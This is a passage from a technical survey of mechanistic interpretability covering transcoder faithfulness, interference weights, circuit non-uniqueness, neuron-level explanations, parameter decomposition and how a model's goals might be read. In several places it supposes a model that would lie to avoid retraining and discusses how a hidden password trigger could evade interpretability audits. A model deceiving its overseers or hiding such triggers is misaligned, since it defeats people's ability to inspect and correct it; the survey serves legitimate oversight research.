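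Suppose the right option gains 3 points for being correct and loses 2.5 because the harm features are active on it, leaving 0.5. If the wrong option gains 1 point and loses nothing, the head attends more to the wrong option.

The difference matters for predicting new cases. If refusal acted on correctness, it would make Claude less likely to choose right answers of any kind. If it acts on apparent harm, making the wrong option look more harmful should make Claude more likely to choose the right one. When the researchers strengthened the harm feature on the wrong option, accuracy rose to 81%.

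The account is incomplete. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the correct answer, perhaps because several features and layers represent harm together. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not characterize. They also do not know how the mechanism arose. The base model, which had not been through Claude's later training, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement.

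### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can also predict a block's output correctly but compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a model that takes the absolute value of every number in a list. Two features per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned these features. When Olah made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognized this list and produced the whole answer at once. The original model treats the list like any other, but using one active feature instead of three reduces the transcoder's sparsity penalty. The same pressure would produce a giraffe feature in Bushnaq's drawing model.

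A small change to the input exposes the mistake. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output should change, but the extra feature responds to the whole list, so it raises the first three outputs together. Olah found that he could remove the extra feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the original does. He doubts that a perfect match is the right aim for real models, because superposition would blur these responses.

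Olah considers this a more serious fault than an awkward choice of features in a sparse autoencoder. A poor autoencoder description of the activations makes the computation harder to understand, but a transcoder substitutes for the computation, so it can lead people to false conclusions about new inputs. The requirement that the transcoder match the model's output at every layer gives some protection, just as two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program.

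A cross-layer transcoder has less of this protection, because it can skip steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave their test model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced this to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model works by gradual reinforcement.

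They also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This supports using the graphs to form hypotheses about a few steps at a time, but a long chain of steps should be tested separately.

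### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so it can't establish that a model will never do something on any prompt. The virtual weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so researchers might hope to read those instead. The main obstacle is that many of these weights serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces these purposeless weights to superposition.

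The pentagon of five features shows how misleading weights arise. That network only had to copy each feature to itself, so an ideal set of weights would contain five 1s and twenty 0s. Because the directions overlap, each feature also has a weight of 0.31 to its two neighbors and −0.81 to the other two. Someone reading these weights as a circuit would conclude that each feature promotes two others and strongly suppresses the remaining two, but the weights between different features are only a side effect of having fewer dimensions than features. Ignoring small weights would not solve the problem in general, because useful and useless weights can be the same size.

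*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an interference weight in a trained one-layer transformer. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse, though contributions from other parts of the model normally outweigh it.

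The researchers expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss, which was about 3.3 at the end of training, by only 0.01. But they estimated that even this single-layer model would still have tens of millions of useful weights. They suspect that a better set of basic parts would reduce that number.

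Attribution graphs were partly a way to avoid this problem. They include only features active on the prompt, so they don't cover other prompts. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably largely ignore interference weights, because training gives the model no reason to rely on them, but they aren't fully convinced. They mention the hypothesis that such weights help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Anyone worried about rare triggers also has reason to be cautious about ignoring these weights.

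### One behavior, many circuits

Even with correct features and faithful transcoders, researchers may not find a unique circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two parts of a model, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A common test of a proposed circuit is to switch off everything else and see whether the behavior survives. A alone, B alone, and the pair together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, although the model uses both.

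Switching off A and B separately in the full model shows that neither is the whole circuit, because each time the other keeps the output on. Only the pair fits both results. However, researchers have to choose their interventions carefully. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that disrupting parts one at a time reveals all the parts of an AND-like circuit but misses the parallel parts of an OR-like one.

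Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguity systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and then tested every possible circuit in the network. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and on average there were 536 different ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons.

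Stricter tests still left more than one explanation. The researchers proposed two algorithms for XOR and required the network to respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network, including perfect mappings for both algorithms. More than one explanation remained even when they chose the simplest. In further experiments, wider networks allowed many more explanations, while networks that had to learn several tasks at once allowed fewer.

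These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem in large models too. It proves, under certain assumptions, that a large model has so many possible circuits that some with little overlap will produce nearly the same output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

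The methods for finding circuits also add ambiguity. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuit found, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit has two expected properties, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter across examples of the task. It is specific if removing it hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models.

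Circuits made of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to the task. With one standard method for finding circuits, the parts that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 89% of the circuit for a single example. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits made of neurons were more specific but less consistent. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29 points more than removing another task's, but the recurring neurons made up only 4% of the circuit for a typical example. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

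The choice of method also mattered. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find the circuit for the same task, only 23% of the heads and blocks that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. By comparison, circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

This complicates the claim by some skeptics that a model's goals lie in its circuits. They are right that a list of features doesn't determine the computation, as the password example shows. But a researcher who finds a circuit that explains a behavior can't assume that it is the only one. Skeptics can answer that the weights determine exactly what the model does on every input, and that only people's simplified accounts of it are ambiguous. This is true, but people need a simplified account because they can't follow billions of weights.

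Defenders of circuit research reply that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model, an argument Méloux and colleagues discuss. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The reply holds only if the competing circuits give the same predictions on every input that matters, including untested ones, such as a stranger's request for the password.

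They can also argue that overlap between circuits is not a defect. Li and Subramani suggest that a model may use the same general machinery for many tasks, which could help it handle new ones. Researchers also have evidence that the connections they trace contain real information. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change the model's behavior.

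Lindsey and colleagues claim less for their own examples, which they call existence proofs. They compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. By that standard the rhyme example succeeds, because one well-tested case is enough to show that Claude sometimes plans ahead. To show that a model never plans to deceive anyone, researchers would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce such a plan, including on the kinds of prompts that attribution graphs don't explain satisfactorily.

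## Reading computation from neurons and weights

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders describe a model through a second network, which may reach the right output by different steps than the model does. In 2026, several groups proposed naming parts that the model itself computes with. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because if we know what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream, we know both a feature the model uses and a step of its computation. Other researchers look for such parts in the weights.

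### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons looked like a poor choice in earlier tests because Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than features to account for how a model chooses verb forms. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work should have compared features with the neurons inside the feedforward block, which are special directions, rather than with the entries of the block's output, which are not.

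They ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons with the largest estimated effects and 40 other pairs to test them. The score m is the margin by which the model prefers the correct verb. To see whether the chosen neurons are enough, they set all the other neurons to their average activity and calculated

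faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where m(none) is the margin when every neuron is at its average. They then did the reverse, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages, and put the new margin into the same formula. They call this result completeness, and it should be close to 0. Suppose the margin is 4 for the whole model, 0 for m(none), 3.8 with only the circuit working and 0.2 with only the circuit averaged out. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. The second measure catches a mistake that the first one misses, which is to accept one of two parallel parts as the whole circuit.

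Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from block outputs. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders, and circuits of about 200 neurons then scored almost perfectly on both measures. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example and found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by steering these groups.

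Neurons need no second network and leave no error terms. But the estimates treat attention patterns as fixed, as attribution graphs do, so the circuit doesn't explain why the model makes the verb agree with "secretaries" rather than "cars".

### Rereading the evidence for superposition

A circuit can be small even if nobody understands its neurons. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that people can understand most of them, in an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that models are readable, so tests by other groups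 are especially valuable.

Cammarata's main estimate concerns Qwen3-32B. In this model and many other recent ones, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the activation h:

output = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g · h is 2, the gate is 1.76. The output is then 5.3 if u · h is 3, and −5.3 if u · h is −3. A neuron can therefore add or subtract its vector, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

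From preliminary audits, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this problem and says the number should only be a rough guide. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures in their strong activations.

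He also reexamined the examples that had persuaded researchers, including him, that networks store unrelated things together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early vision network, had seemed readable. When he retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smallest had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated features together, the smallest versions should instead have had the most incoherent neurons.

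According to MIT Technology Review's account, summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both share. Cammarata also returned to a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. He and Olah had thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because neurons come to respond to more things step by step during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

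The retrained vision networks are good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. They are weaker evidence about language, where features are much rarer and superposition should therefore be more useful. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the opposite premise, that neurons with several distinct meanings are widespread in language models, and uses several AI agents to describe them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, for explaining the vision network AlexNet. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so its architecture may be the cause there too.

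*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the question of whether neurons have clear meanings from the question of whether superposition occurs. Superposition could occur even if every neuron had a clear meaning. A large model has far more neurons than the residual stream has entries, so the vectors that neurons add to the stream can't all be perpendicular.

Turner and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of readable parts would have to pass information through this narrow channel, and there would probably still be interference weights between the parts. If Cammarata is right, researchers can label a model's neurons without first building a dictionary, but they will still have to tell useful connections from interference.

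### What neuron descriptions can predict

In November 2026, Goodfire published systematic tests of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons belong to small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first tested how many of these neurons matter for each token. When they switched off the 92.2% with the weakest activations on each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

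This supports concentrating on strong activations, though it doesn't show that anyone can understand them. If loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to training with only about 56% as much compute. OpenAI measured a much larger rise for its GPT-4 dictionary, equivalent to training with a tenth of the compute.

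Tigges and colleagues next looked at what activates each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output. They grouped the times a neuron was active by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Because a mode includes causes and effects, it comes closer to explaining computation than a label based only on texts does. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

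Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways. In the first test, another model used the description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This comparison is fairly easy because random texts seldom mention any city in Colorado, for example, so a description such as "cities in Colorado" could pass even if the neuron responded only to Denver.

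The second test required the model to predict the neuron's strength token by token. The researchers switched off the neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, then put in the predicted values wherever the neuron was strongly active. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, so the share of the total damage may be lower. If at most 80% of the damage could be undone, for example, the descriptions would have undone about 58% of the total. The test is demanding because a description has to be right about strength as well as topic. But it replaces one neuron while the rest of the model runs normally, so it doesn't show how errors would build up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons together.

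In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Writing these texts required more than summarizing known examples.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream. They used this approach to answer earlier objections that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, that representations change between layers, and that models spread facts over many neurons. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the Gospel writer John. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't include the name.

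Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion article, they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

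The "John" neuron would count as clean by this measure and as a mixture by the older one. To predict the model's behavior, people need to know both what activates a neuron and what it adds, because someone who knows only that it adds "John" can't say when it will do so.

### Objections to the neuron evidence

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model, so the critics writing as inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest version has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four families of ordinary models, which have no separate experts:

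| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers don't contradict the circuits of 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues looked for what decides between two forms of a verb, while inneratom-ai counted everything needed to predict the next token almost as well as before. A large count doesn't make any single neuron harder to understand, but explaining everything the largest Gemma 3 computes on one token would require combining hundreds of thousands of neuron descriptions.

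The critics also found that Goodfire's percentage leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is always on, unlike the experts chosen by the router. Goodfire left this expert intact. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. The corrected figures are higher, but 12% is still a small minority of the active neurons.

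A neuron in an expert may also seem selective because the router has already sorted the text, since the neuron receives only the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed. It plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate directly.

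The results may also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying gibberish, invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, tokens known to cause strange behavior, developers' system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The essay also proposes that any explanation should predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

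Goodfire's third test partly answers this objection, because the agents wrote texts beyond the original collection. But they wrote those texts to fit a description they already had, so they would be unlikely to discover that a neuron responds to a secret string that no description mentions.

Researchers also need to test their methods on systems where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. It warns that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues compared their modes with random directions in the trained model. This is a useful control, but a different one from testing the method on an untrained network.

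*Media Monitor* summarizes two other critics who doubted the larger conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Goodfire's later experiments give considerable support to Cammarata's hunch about neurons. Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate can both be roughly right, because the 90% is the share of poles with one main job, while Hilton was writing about how the whole model works.

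Neurons are also found only in feedforward blocks. Even if we could clearly describe every neuron in a model, we might not know how its attention heads determine which earlier words those neurons receive information about.

### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Attention is one reason to look at weights instead, since every part of a transformer has them. Weights are also what training changes. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) makes the basic argument for this approach, that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there. The method, parameter decomposition, splits a model's weights into many pieces that add up to the original weights, so that only a few pieces matter on any one input.

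The weight matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 3) is the sum of two simpler matrices. The first, with both rows equal to (1, 1), measures how far an activation points along (1, 1). The second, with rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2), measures how far it points along (1, −1). For the activation (1, 1), the full matrix and the first matrix both produce (2, 2), and the second produces zero. For (1, −1), only the second contributes to the output. Each of the four original weights is the sum of one entry from each matrix, so nobody could find the two matrices by inspecting the weights one at a time.

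The first version of the method was impractical because each piece was as large as the whole model, so a thousand pieces took as much memory as a thousand models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used pieces like those above, each of which reads one direction and writes another. For a matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, storing such a piece takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

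*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied an improved method to a complete language model. The pieces must add up to the model's weights, each piece should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on each input. The method also requires what the paper calls mechanistic faithfulness: the pieces that don't matter on an input can be removed, completely or partly, in any combination without changing the output.

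The phrase "in any combination" matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the same number, removing both changes nothing, so they might seem unused, but removing only one changes the result by 5. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so during training an adversary searches for the removals that do the most damage, and the method adjusts the pieces until even those have little effect.

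This requirement should also discourage the mistake in Bushnaq's imaginary drawing model, where a dictionary learned a feature for each animal. A sparse autoencoder can switch off its elephant feature when the request is for a giraffe, but an elephant piece of a weight matrix would still respond to every trait the two animals share. Removing that piece would therefore spoil the giraffe too. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting of this kind than in transcoders. Their pieces were about as easy to interpret and gave a better trade-off between the number of active parts and accuracy under standard training.

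The most distinctive results concern attention, where the pieces typically span several heads. This suggests that individual heads are often the wrong units. In one layer, two pieces interact to detect phrases such as "it is". One responds to certain forms of the verb "to be" at the current position, and the other responds to "it" earlier in the text. Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed would have treated the result of this match as given. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her", and edited its weights by hand to change how it predicts words for emotions.

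The model in these experiments has four layers and 67 million parameters, about one five-hundredth the size of the model Goodfire used to test neurons. The circuits are still graphs for particular behaviors, and Bushnaq and colleagues say more work is needed on how the pieces combine.

The pieces must add up to the original weights, which is attractive for safety because no part of the model is left out. The weights behind an assistant's response to a secret string would have to be somewhere in the sum. However, the adversary chooses only which pieces to remove, from a model running on inputs the researchers chose. If those inputs never include the string, nothing in the method would favor separating the rule for it from the other weights, and the rule might remain in the leftover part that makes the sum exact.

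### Models trained to have few connections

A more radical option is to train a model that is easier to read. Bricken and colleagues had concluded that making activations sparse would not achieve this. Researchers at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes their models, in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero. A neuron with a thousand incoming and a thousand outgoing connections has a million two-step paths running through it. With ten of each, it has only a hundred, which a person could check.

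To find a circuit, the researchers removed parts of the model until only those needed for a simple task remained. On average across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections.

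*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined whether people can explain individual weights in these models. It tested OpenAI's sparse model for code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. But the same weight can belong to several circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation based on one kind of text may be incomplete.

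At a given size, a model with fewer connections predicts text less well. OpenAI's researchers also had trouble keeping their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Nobody has shown that a model of this kind can compete with the systems people use.

OpenAI's researchers therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing model, and "bridges" that translate activations between the two, so that a mix of layers from both models would still predict text well. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use a bridge to test the corresponding change in the ordinary one. But the sparse model is again a second network, which may compute the same activations differently.

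## Whether a model's goals lie in features or in circuits

A goal is a lasting disposition to choose actions by their expected results. A chess program that picks whichever move it calculates will lead to a win has the goal of winning. It still has that goal between games, because it would choose moves the same way in a new game. A model's goals matter for safety because they help predict what it will do in untested situations.

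A model can represent a goal without having it. Suppose a feature with the correct label "deception" is active while a language model does each of these things:

- It reads a spy novel.
- It notices that a witness is lying.
- It writes a liar's lines in a play, and has to predict what someone with the liar's goals would say.
- It plans to tell its user something false so that the user will believe it.

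The model itself is trying to deceive someone only in the last case, and even then it may have no lasting goal. If someone asks it to help keep a birthday party secret, it might plan one lie and have no tendency to lie afterwards. A model with a dangerous goal would also probably lie to achieve something else, such as avoiding retraining, and the label "deception" doesn't describe that aim.

### From content to role

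Skeptics about features can argue that a correctly labeled feature shows that a model represents some content, but whether that content is a goal depends on its role, meaning what activates it and what the model does as a result. The connections between the model's parts determine that role. If so, people who have read only the labels can't tell which contents are goals.

This argument combines points from several authors, none of whom states all of it. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the clearest case for separating content from role. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't determine the system's attitude toward it. A system might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain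 group because it believes this, because it is supposing it for the sake of argument, or because it wants it to happen.

Chalmers wants researchers to identify an AI system's propositional attitudes (states such as belief and desire) as well as its concepts. His ideal is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move. He expects the research to take decades. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he allows a broad sense of "goal" in which even a thermostat has one.

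Chalmers also describes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents: information, meaning what the state correlates with, and use, meaning what the state leads the system to do. On a common view, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true, so desire is defined by use. Labels written from the texts that activate a feature mostly describe information. Liu and Deng's work shows that labels can also describe a feature's direct effect on the output, but making the word "lie" more likely is very different from choosing to lie because of the expected result.

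He considers sparse autoencoders better suited to finding concepts than propositions or attitudes. Some features might stand for attitudes, but the autoencoder doesn't separate them from features that stand for concepts. For example, the flattery feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could represent the concept of flattery, or it could be a trait that makes the model flatter people whether or not it has the concept. Training a classifier to read a model's goals raises a different problem. Researchers can check a classifier for beliefs against facts about the world, such as which squares on a game board are occupied, but they have no comparable list of a model's true goals.

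Chalmers distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositions that are usually inactive, which it would encode in its weights. On this account, a log of active features could show at most the goals currently affecting the model. Chalmers doesn't conclude, however, that goals lie in circuits.

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the risk of human extinction from superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that interpretability researchers usually study an AI's activations, which bear on what it is thinking, and not its parameters, which bear on the harder question of why it thinks that.

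Their main example is a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. Asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, Llama 3.1 8B chose 9.11. Some of the most active parts of the model had descriptions that mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

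Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares contrast it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it and predicted the effect of changing any of them. A description such as "related to dates" covers only part of what a number in a language model does.

This supports the skeptics' claim that people need to know a part's role. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that goals lie in circuits. They think that even someone who knew everything about an AI's weights and activations could be puzzled by its behavior, because this knowledge is at too low a level. Researchers who study circuits are more hopeful. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, says their aims include predicting how models will act in new situations and safely modifying an AI's goals.

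### A search that people could redirect

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes a design that would need both features and circuits. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he supposes that a trained AI contains a general search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. He also supposes that the AI has an internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. Researchers would find both and rewire the search process to aim at the concept.

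In such a system, a complete and correctly labeled dictionary would contain the concept of the user's intention whether or not the search aimed at it. To identify the goal, researchers would need to understand one circuit very well, so that they knew which part of the network the search takes its goal from. They could then read the goal from the label of whatever feature was there.

Commenters on the essay doubted that advanced systems would work this way. One argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, shortcuts that usually work. A model that can compare only ten plans, or even a million, depends heavily on whatever suggests those plans, so redirecting the final comparison might change little. Another cited Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics for winning. Someone who wanted it to have as many pawns as possible would have to replace those heuristics,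 because they would no longer help.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination helps the search whichever square is chosen as the destination. He also pointed out that people can take on almost any task, from finding housing to moderating a debate, which suggests that their search can accept many goals.

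The disagreement matters for reading goals as well as for changing them. If most of a system's choices come from heuristics that training shaped for one purpose, that purpose is spread across the heuristics. A researcher could correctly read the goal at the input to the search and still mispredict what the system does, because the heuristics might never generate the plans that best achieve that goal.

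### A maze and a warehouse

These ideas are easier to test in small game-playing networks, because researchers know the rules and can see what the network achieves. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. The researchers ran it on the same maze with and without the cheese and called the difference between the activations the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector while the network ran, the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were not there.

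In a few mazes, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese had different effects, so the researchers regard "hides the cheese" as a good approximation of what the subtraction does. They also found several channels, each a grid of activations corresponding to the maze, that track where the cheese is. By changing the activations in these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went.

A label such as "cheese is here" would fit these channels just as well in a network that avoided cheese. The researchers knew that this network seeks cheese because they watched it, and the intervention confirmed that it uses the channels to do so. But the channels don't explain why the mouse sometimes went to the upper right corner when the cheese was elsewhere. During training, the cheese had always been near that corner. Since the corner is always in the same place, a network could favor it through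 fixed weights, without any feature that becomes active when the corner matters.

A network that plays Sokoban shows more fully how a plan arises. In this puzzle, a player has to push boxes onto target squares without getting them stuck. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They found that it stores its future moves in what they call path channels. For example, a high activation at one square of the "right" channel means the network will push a box to the right when the box is on that square.

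The weights between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a row and its target is in column 5. A push to the right takes the box to column 3, so the weights extend the plan from column 2 to column 3, and then to column 4. They also extend it backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so a different route can emerge.

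The path channels show the network's current plan, which lasts only as long as the puzzle. The weights show why its plans lead boxes to targets and how a plan would change if someone moved a wall. The weights are therefore much closer to the standing disposition in the definition of a goal, as the skeptics would expect.

But the same result also partly supports the optimists. An accurate label for a path channel has to mention a future push, so the labels for this network's features include plans as well as objects. The researchers still had to establish what the channels do before they could label them this way. They also had the advantage of knowing which outcome training rewarded, and they understood only part of the network.

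### Persona features

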